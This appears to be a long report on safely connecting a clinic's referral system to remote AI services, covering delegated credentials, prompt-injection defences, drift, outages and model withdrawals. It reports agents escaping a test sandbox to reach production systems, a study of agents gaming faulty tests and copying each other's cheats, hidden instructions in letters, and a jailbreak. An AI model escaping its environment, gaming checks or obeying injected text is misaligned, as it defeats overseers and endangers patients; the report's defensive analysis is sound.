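Suppose the hospital's agent books the appointment and asks a transport company's agent to arrange a lift. The transport agent needs the appointment time from the clinic's calendar, and the hospital's agent could most easily give it access by forwarding the token that the clinic gave the hospital. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits MCP servers from forwarding the tokens they receive.

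If the hospital forwarded the token, the transport company could do everything the clinic had allowed the hospital to do. The clinic's logs might attribute the transport company's requests to the hospital, which would confuse later investigations. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that a client could use a forwarded token to bypass the intermediate server's limits and checks. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use that token at the others.

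The transport company should instead have its own credential that covers only its part of the job. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a signed credential that names the person responsible, the agent, the permitted action and the period covered. In its example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires automatically at the end of that period, but Alice can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. The clinic's version might let the transport company read the time of one appointment and expire after ten minutes, so a thief who copied it would gain very little.

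Current systems only partly support this. AGNTCY's system lets an administrator list the tools an agent may call and require approval for some of them, and it checks these rules at every call. These permissions apply to the agent whatever its task. AGNTCY has sketched a credential tied to a single task but does not issue one yet. The credential would also record the chain of agents and narrow the permissions at each step. Even then, a server could check only the action and the record involved, not whether reading the appointment serves the purpose for which the clinic delegated the work.

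AGNTCY supports its case with an incident during a security evaluation at OpenAI. Agents assigned to solve a benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face in search of anything that might help. AGNTCY argues that tying authority to the agent instead of the task makes such escapes possible. Narrow credentials would limit what an agent can do with the access it has been given, but would not stop it from exploiting an unknown flaw to break in.

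### Deciding what to delegate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, starts with the choice of task. It proposes weighing how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo it and how much private information the other agent needs. A draft email is easy to discard, but sending an email, making a financial trade or deleting a database calls for much tighter limits on the agent's authority.

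Their central safety rule is "contract-first decomposition", under which a system delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If it can't, it divides the task into smaller parts until it can. The clinic could make finding a free date and extracting the patient's drugs separate tasks, because software can check the date against the calendar and the drugs against the letter. But no automatic test can confirm that a fainting episode is urgent, however finely the clinic divides the work. That judgment would have to stay with a person, or with a system the clinic has reason to trust.

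Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains in which each agent carries out any request that does not break an explicit rule. A small misunderstanding at the start can then spread through the whole chain. They want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but doesn't make sense in context. They would also have agents and their customers agree in advance on monitoring, privacy and penalties, with protection for both sides. They accept that for short, low-risk jobs this overhead could outweigh the value of the task. The proposal is a framework without experiments, so it doesn't measure how much harm these rules would prevent.

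### Agents that copy each other's cheating

An agent in a chain can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents, even when there is no attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring code to the tests and let them report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

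When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat helped only partly, since a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record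 cheated too.

Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that assigned different records to different agents, because cheating and the number of cheating neighbours both rose over time. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends on the task.

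Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When a record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. All the tasks involved code with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are no basis for expecting 94% of scheduling agents to copy a shortcut.

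The results still suggest precautions for the clinic. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The clinic could therefore start a new conversation for each referral and keep other agents' rejected work out of it. It should also keep some of its checks private. If agents know that the software accepts any booking in an existing department, they may learn to satisfy that check instead of choosing the right department.

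### Narrowing what a reply can do

A strict reply format is the easiest defence to set up. Suppose a clinic accepts only replies that name one of 12 departments, one of three levels of urgency and one of 60 open dates. That allows 12 × 3 × 60 = 2,160 possible bookings, none of which can delete a file or send a letter to a stranger. An attacker can still choose the worst of these bookings. The protection weakens if the clinic adds a free-text field and passes its contents to another model, because the text can carry new instructions.

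A fixed reply format isn't enough for jobs that need several tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates instructions from data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the job. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools, and it returns only the values the program asks for. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

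For the clinic, the program would extract the facts from the letter, choose a department, find a date and book it. A request for the patient list hidden in the letter could not add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received the letter. A rule could also bar the program from using any value from the letter to determine where the clinic sends data.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Microsoft's FIDES, from the same year, also tracks where data came from but lets the model plan as it goes. It blocks sensitive actions once untrusted data has influenced the plan.

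Writing a program first may not always make an agent less capable. In Rai's tests, Qwen completed 99.2% of tasks when it wrote programs and 85.7% when it used ordinary tool calls. Writing programs also used 84% fewer tokens. But Rai was measuring efficiency, and the system tested did not track where values came from or enforce CaMeL's rules.

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions untrusted text can cause, but not whether the values extracted from that text are true. A hidden line could cause the reading model to report that Mrs Halvorsen's symptoms are mild, and the program would run as written and book a late appointment. Someone also has to write the rules. A planning model that learned a harmful behaviour in training could write a bad program without seeing any hostile text.

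The clinic's own software should also limit actions, whatever any model sends back. It can allow one booking per letter, block cancellations and stop if the rate of urgent bookings suddenly rises or falls sharply. Such narrow rules are easier to write for a clinic than for a coding agent, which legitimately runs thousands of different commands. Attackers who know the rules may still get around them, as they did with the strict gate that Liu and colleagues tested. A wrong booking that stays within the rules will also get through.

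The remaining safeguard is human approval, which works only if the person has enough information and attention to notice a problem. AGNTCY's design would show the approver both the original goal and the specific action, because neither is enough on its own. The clinic's receptionist would also need to see the relevant lines of the letter. If the clinic handles 50 letters a day and one booking in a thousand is harmful, the receptionist will see a harmful one about every 20 working days. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people become less reliable at finding errors when they check long chains of reasoning and switch between tasks.

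The clinic can reserve staff attention for steps it can't undo. Software can hold a slot without approval, since anyone can release it later. A person should approve a message to the patient or the cancellation of someone else's appointment. Urgency ratings need a different rule, because the clinic can easily change a calendar entry but can't undo the weeks a patient has spent waiting. It could accept "urgent" ratings automatically, up to a daily limit, and send any "routine" rating to a nurse when the letter mentions fainting, chest pain or another warning sign. A simple word search on the clinic's own computer can find those letters, and no remote reply can turn it off.

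## Changes, errors and outages at the remote service

The clinic tested its referral system on the model as it behaved then, but the provider can change that behaviour without changing the model's name. Engineers call this drift. It usually has a more innocent cause than deliberate substitution, but it can still lead the system to refer a patient to the wrong department.

### What a dated name fixes

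The simplest cause of a change in the model is an alias, a short model name that the provider points to a newer version when it releases one. A dated name such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` refers to a single version.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. A person would hardly notice these marks, but they would break any software that ran the reply directly.

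A clinic that requests a dated version of a model should keep getting the same weights. The provider can still change the software and processors that run them, its safety filters and any default settings that the clinic hasn't overridden. Products built on a model, such as coding agents, also have hidden instructions, which the company can rewrite at any time.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, shows how the handling of traffic can accidentally make replies worse. Customers sometimes suspect that providers lower quality on purpose when their servers are busy, for example by making the model reason less. Anthropic says in the postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

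### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on processors from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own software adjustments. In August 2025 three bugs overlapped.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming option to read a million tokens at once, and the replies were worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so some users got bad replies repeatedly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

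A clinic sending 50 letters a day to Sonnet 4 would have had one misrouted every two or three days in early August. At the worst hour's rate, it would have had eight a day.

The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's processors. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

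The third bug was in the step that picks each token. The software ranks the candidate tokens by probability and discards the unlikely ones. Anthropic's models calculate the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had converted some of the operations to 32 bits. This mismatch could change which token ranked first, and the most likely token was sometimes discarded. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and when the server processed certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed that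 the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected that it affected two others.

Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, after weeks of complaints. The early reports looked like the usual variation in user feedback. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples to reproduce. Because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, the reports did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic closed its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

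A dated model name would not have helped, because none of these bugs changed the model's weights. Customers who reached Claude through another cloud company were less affected. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs did not affect those platforms.

### A similar episode in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published another account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the model servers worked normally, and the faults were in the products built on them.

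On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. The company told users about the change, but most kept the new default and many found the agent less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. The bug also made the cache less useful, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

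The last change, made on 16 April, added a hidden instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks and found no harm. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

These changes affected users of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not customers who called the API directly with their own instructions and settings. A clinic that had built its booking system on the toolkit could therefore have had worse results without changing anything itself.

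One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed her records of 6,852 sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from reading code before editing it towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms largely match. An outsider with good logs could therefore measure a change that the provider's tests had missed.

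### Setting an alarm

The clinic can also monitor drift with invented referrals like those for checking a reseller. It could send the same 100 every morning, with the same instructions and settings. Some should be borderline, because a model can get worse and still handle the obvious ones. The clinic should run each borderline referral several times, since a single changed answer may only be ordinary variation. At the invented prices used earlier, 100 requests would cost about 93 cents.

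The clinic then has to decide how many errors in a morning should trigger an investigation. Suppose the model normally has a 95% chance of getting each case right, independently of the others. It will get about five wrong a day, sometimes two and sometimes nine. The table shows the effects of three alarm thresholds.

| Alarm when the model misses | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if accuracy falls to 92% | Average delay if accuracy falls to 90% |
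|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8 days | 1.8 days | 1.3 days |
| 10 or more | 35 days | 3.6 days | 1.8 days |
| 13 or more | Nearly 2 years | 18 days | 5 days |

A low alarm threshold reveals problems quickly, but staff who get a false alarm every week will soon ignore the alarms. With a high threshold, false alarms are rare, but a three-point drop takes more than two weeks to detect.

The clinic can do better by adding up evidence from day to day. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes each morning:

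S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + misses − 7)

On a typical morning with five misses, the score falls by two or stays at zero. If accuracy drops to 92%, misses rise to an average of eight and the score tends to climb. With an alarm at a score of 8, the clinic would notice this drop after about a week, compared with 18 days for the highest threshold in the table, and would have even fewer false alarms than with that threshold. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

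Real cases aren't independent, because the same few hard ones tend to go wrong every time. The clinic should therefore run the set for a few weeks first and base its threshold on the variation it finds. It should also record when it changes its own prompts or software, or it may blame the provider for the effects of those changes.

No daily set of this size would have caught the routing error in early August 2025. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about one of the 100 test requests would have gone to a wrong server, and its answer might still have been right. The clinic's tests could also have gone to healthy servers while its real letters kept returning to a faulty one. The clinic therefore also needs to monitor its live traffic. It can track the share of referrals rated urgent, the length of replies, the tokens billed, invalid tool calls and the number of bookings that staff correct. A sudden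 change in any of these is a reason to rerun the test set and compare hosts before blaming the model, because the change could come from the patients, for example during flu season.

### How often the services fail

Outages are easier to notice than drift, but public figures on outages measure different things. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that measures internet services. Ookla analysed problem reports that US users submitted to the website Downdetector from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, disruption days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT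 for 2.

These counts come from user reports, so they depend on how many people use a service and how readily they complain. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median and made later spikes more likely to cross the threshold. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in that quarter, but it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025. The counts also mostly reflect people using the apps, and a clinic connected to an API can be unaffected when an app's login fails.

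Providers' status pages report uptime separately for their APIs, usually over the previous 90 days. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) took the April figure below from such data and called it substandard for business systems. The June and August figures come from Anthropic's status pages (Anthropic, 2026; Anthropic, 2026). The September figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

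| 90 days ending | Service | Reported uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | Claude API | About 99.05% | About 20 hours |
| 10 June | Claude API | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| 26 August | Claude API | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| 4 September | Claude API | 99.5% | 11 hours |
| 4 September | OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

The Claude API became more reliable over these months, though incidents continued. A 73-minute incident on 16 November affected both the API and Anthropic's apps (Anthropic, 2026). APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report* (2026) reports 11 major incidents at Anthropic and six at OpenAI in October, based on each company's own severity ratings.

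An average uptime figure can hide failures that affect a particular customer. OpenAI's *System status* states that its figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, so a clinic that uses one model could have much lower uptime in a given month than the page shows. Uptime also measures only whether the service answered, so a prompt reply that names the wrong department doesn't lower it.

Status pages can be late or unavailable. Notebookcheck found that complaints on Downdetector rose before the official notices appeared on 3 September. On 14 August, some customers could not reach Anthropic's status page for about three hours because of a problem with its security certificate. The clinic's own record of failed and slow requests is a more direct measure of problems with the service.

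A tool can also fail while the model keeps working. For about a day from 12 November, Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 returned errors for many mail, calendar and search requests because of a fault in Microsoft's service. If the clinic had kept its appointments in a Microsoft calendar and relied on that connection, the model might have read every letter without being able to book any appointments.

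### Three services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

Claude's main disruption ran from about 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and affected several models on the API as well as the apps. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Grok's problems began at 13:30 and lasted about three and a half hours for some services. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex followed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported a routing error at OpenAI from about 14:43 until a fix at 15:17, and a second period of errors later.

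No provider reported a common cause. OpenAI attributed the first period to its routing error, and Anthropic referred only to an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026).

One such partner is Anthropic, which agreed in May to use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceXAI owns the chips there, so a failure at the centre could have affected both Claude and Grok, but neither company has confirmed that this happened. Anthropic also rents machines from several other suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use the centre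 for subscribers to its chatbot, whereas the September outage also affected the API.

The other theories have less evidence. Some reports blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Azure's published history. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

### What a second provider adds

A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If the clinic has two such providers and their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

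0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the clinic would have neither provider for about 13 minutes a year.

Two providers can share a data centre, a cloud company or a piece of software. Suppose each provider is down for 0.5% of the year, and a tenth of that downtime comes from failures that take down both. These shared failures last 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 of the year, or 4.38 hours. The remaining failures are independent and overlap for 0.0045 × 0.0045 of the year, or about 11 minutes. Both providers are therefore down at the same time for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as if all their failures were independent.

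A second provider would still cut the clinic's downtime by about 90%. But the clinic shouldn't plan on only 13 minutes of overlapping downtime a year unless it knows that the two services have nothing important in common, which customers can rarely find out. On 3 September, a clinic using Claude with Grok as its backup could have had trouble at both APIs for up to 2 hours and 46 minutes. If the two services failed independently, that much overlap would be expected to take more than 12 years to accumulate.

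A small model on the clinic's own machine might help more than a third large provider. The small model would be weaker, but it would not share a data centre with either of the existing providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, recommends a backup that runs on different infrastructure and that the customer has already tried and can switch to without changing its code.

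### Retrying without booking twice

The clinic's software needs a timeout, which sets the longest it will wait for a reply, and a rule for whether to retry a failed request. If a normal reply takes up to 40 seconds and the timeout is 20, the software will abandon some requests that would have succeeded, and the clinic may still be charged for them. If the timeout is ten minutes, a dead connection may delay a letter about a fainting patient by that long.

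After a temporary error, such as an overloaded server, the software should wait before retrying and double the wait each time, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. It should add a random amount to each wait so that thousands of customers don't all retry at once. It should not retry after errors that retrying won't fix, such as an invalid key or a badly formed request.

Retries can multiply along the route. If the clinic's software makes up to three attempts, the router makes up to three for each of those, and a library inside the router makes up to three for each of the router's, one letter can produce 27 requests. A struggling provider then receives many times its usual traffic. The clinic should let only one layer retry and limit the total number of attempts.

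After a timeout, the clinic also can't tell whether the request never arrived or the provider completed it and the reply was lost. With a plain model call, sending the letter again uses a few more tokens and exposes the letter a second time, but the clinic's own software still controls the booking. With a remote agent at the hospital, the first request may already have created an appointment, and a second request may create another.

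Engineers use an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same through every retry of a job, to prevent duplicate bookings. The booking system stores the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the stored result and books nothing new. The label has to come from the referral letter rather than the model's reply, because the model may answer differently on a retry. It might offer 14 December the first time and 15 December the next, and software that only checked for identical bookings would accept both. A single-use permission for one booking per letter also prevents duplicates, provided that the calendar checks the permission and marks it as used in one step.

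If the service stays down, the clinic can hold letters in a queue. At 50 letters over an eight-hour day, a three-hour outage would leave about 19 waiting, few enough for staff to sort by hand. The local word search for warning signs can move urgent letters to the front, and the software can pass any letter to a person after it has waited, say, half an hour. When the service returns, the software should release the queue gradually to stay within the provider's rate limits. The queue stores patient letters, so it needs the same protection as the clinic's other records.

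### Where a fallback sends the letter

A router's fallback to another provider can keep the clinic running and also break its privacy arrangements without producing an error.

Suppose the clinic has approved one provider, whose contract covers health data and limits processing to one region. The router's default setting, which nobody at the clinic has checked, allows requests to go to any provider with a comparable model. When the approved provider returns an overload error, the router forwards Mrs Halvorsen's letter to a second company, which has no contract with the clinic and keeps prompts for 30 days in another country. A valid reply arrives within seconds, the software books a cardiology appointment, and the clinic's screen shows nothing unusual.

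The clinic can check which provider the reply names, but by then the letter has been sent, and the router could report a false name. Before sending anything, the clinic should set a list of permitted providers and require an error if none of them is available. Wang and Tian's signed contracts would enforce such a list at a router that supports them. Otherwise, the clinic can turn off the router's automatic fallback and have its own software choose the provider, connecting directly to each permitted one.

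| Fallback | What it helps with | What the clinic has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| The same model at another host | Outages and serving bugs at the first host | A separate contract, retention terms and region |
| Another developer's model | Failures that affect the first model everywhere | The same terms, plus its own tests and alarm thresholds |
| A small local model | Failures of the internet or of every provider | Hardware, and which letters it may decide alone |
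| A queue and staff | Failures of everything else | Who takes over, and after how long |

The clinic should test the second model before needing it, for example by running its 100 referrals through each backup every week. It should also occasionally switch to a backup on purpose, during a quiet hour and with a nurse checking the results, because a backup that nobody has used for a year may have an expired key or an alias that now points to a different model.

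## Who can restrict, change or withdraw the model

If a provider or a government withdraws a model on purpose, there may be nobody working to restore the clinic's service, as the provider would be during an accidental outage. Other hosts of the same model may also have to stop offering it.

### Notice, from a year to a few hours

| What happens | Who decides | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model or a filter refuses a request | The provider | None; the customer finds out when the request fails |
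| A usage policy rules out the customer's purpose | The provider | Whatever the contract promises |
| The customer loses its account | The provider | Often none, if the provider suspects misuse |
| A version or interface retires | The provider | Months, sometimes a year |
| The provider stops selling to the customer for commercial reasons | The provider | Sometimes days |
| A government restricts the model or its maker | A government | From hours to months |

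Refusals can affect customers with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A clinic could have the same problem with a letter about a drug overdose, and it has much less influence with a provider than a federal agency.

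A usage policy works differently, because the model may still answer a request that the policy prohibits. The customer then breaks its contract and may lose its account. A clinic that uses a router can also lose access if another of the router's customers misuses the model, because the provider sees only the router's account and may suspend it.

Providers usually give the most warning when they retire a model or interface. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store conversations with OpenAI and run tools on them. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove this interface one year later and directed them to its newer Responses interface. Developers had to rewrite their software, and OpenAI offered no automatic tool for moving stored conversations. Notice for individual models can be shorter; in 2025, Anthropic's stated minimum was 60 days for publicly released models.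 The clinic would need that time to run its test referrals on the replacement and set new alarm thresholds.

### When a customer's owner is a rival

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a tool for writing software with AI, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had less than five days' notice and lost nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers it expected to keep.

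Windsurf still had some capacity through other hosts, and its users could enter their own Anthropic keys. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access. Cursor, a similar tool that also offered Claude, was in the same position in June 2026 with its $60 billion sale to SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models.

A clinic is unlikely to become Anthropic's rival, but it could lose access to its model if the small company that sells it referral software gets a new owner.

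### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to DW, Fable 5 was widely available to the public, while Anthropic mostly restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 is good at finding security flaws in software, which helps people both fix and exploit them.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive under export control rules. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including foreign nationals among its own employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had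 sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The directive did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic said it had no practical way to apply the restriction selectively, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*. An API key identifies an account, and a whole company can share one key. If a clinic in Ohio employs a Canadian nurse, nothing in its requests shows whether the nurse or an American colleague will read the reply. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough either, because the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States.

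Under such a rule, customers would have to do some of the checking themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a broad restriction could split security teams, which often include people from many countries, and slow their work on fixing flaws.

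Security companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. On the Sunday after the suspension, more than a hundred executives, including some from Anthropic's competitor Google, asked the government to lift its ban. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

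A clinic that had kept its previous Claude model configured could have switched back that evening, while one that had already rewritten its prompts for Fable 5 would have had more work. Few customers can have come to rely heavily on the model in three days, but the same order a year after release would have done much more damage.

### What the government feared, and Anthropic's answer

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had presented only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which this technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar ones without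 a jailbreak, according to Anthropic.

The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all releases of new frontier models, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

This account comes from the company that was losing business, and the government may have had information it didn't share. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the government may have had legitimate security grounds, but that acting this way could weaken US influence abroad. Speed can also matter with a real jailbreak, and a public hearing might teach attackers the method. A confidential review with technical evidence could address some of both sides' concerns, although it would take longer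 than an evening.

Anthropic apologised to customers and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but gave no date. In June, a clinic waiting for the model would have had to choose between a temporary arrangement and a permanent replacement without knowing which it needed. Access later returned, and by late 2026 customers could use Fable 5 through Google Cloud.

Many politicians abroad saw the suspension as proof that the United States could turn off AI services in their countries. Nolan reports that EU institutions estimate that over four-fifths of the EU's technology, and 70% of its cloud computing, comes from outside the EU. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

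### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was about the department's use of Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The department had obtained the models through Anthropic's partners and used them since March 2025. The terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

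In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had raised no such concerns and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

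On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either ban the model by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March. The president had allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. Many other agencies ended their staff's access to Anthropic's models within days. By the end of the following week, the Treasury's systems no longer offered them. An individual user may therefore get very little notice even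 when an order allows a long transition.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed copy

Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Lawfare explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, one of which requires all challenges to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

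Judge Rita Lin decided the other case in San Francisco on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy of Claude Gov. Anthropic only supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and the program could not interfere with the model.

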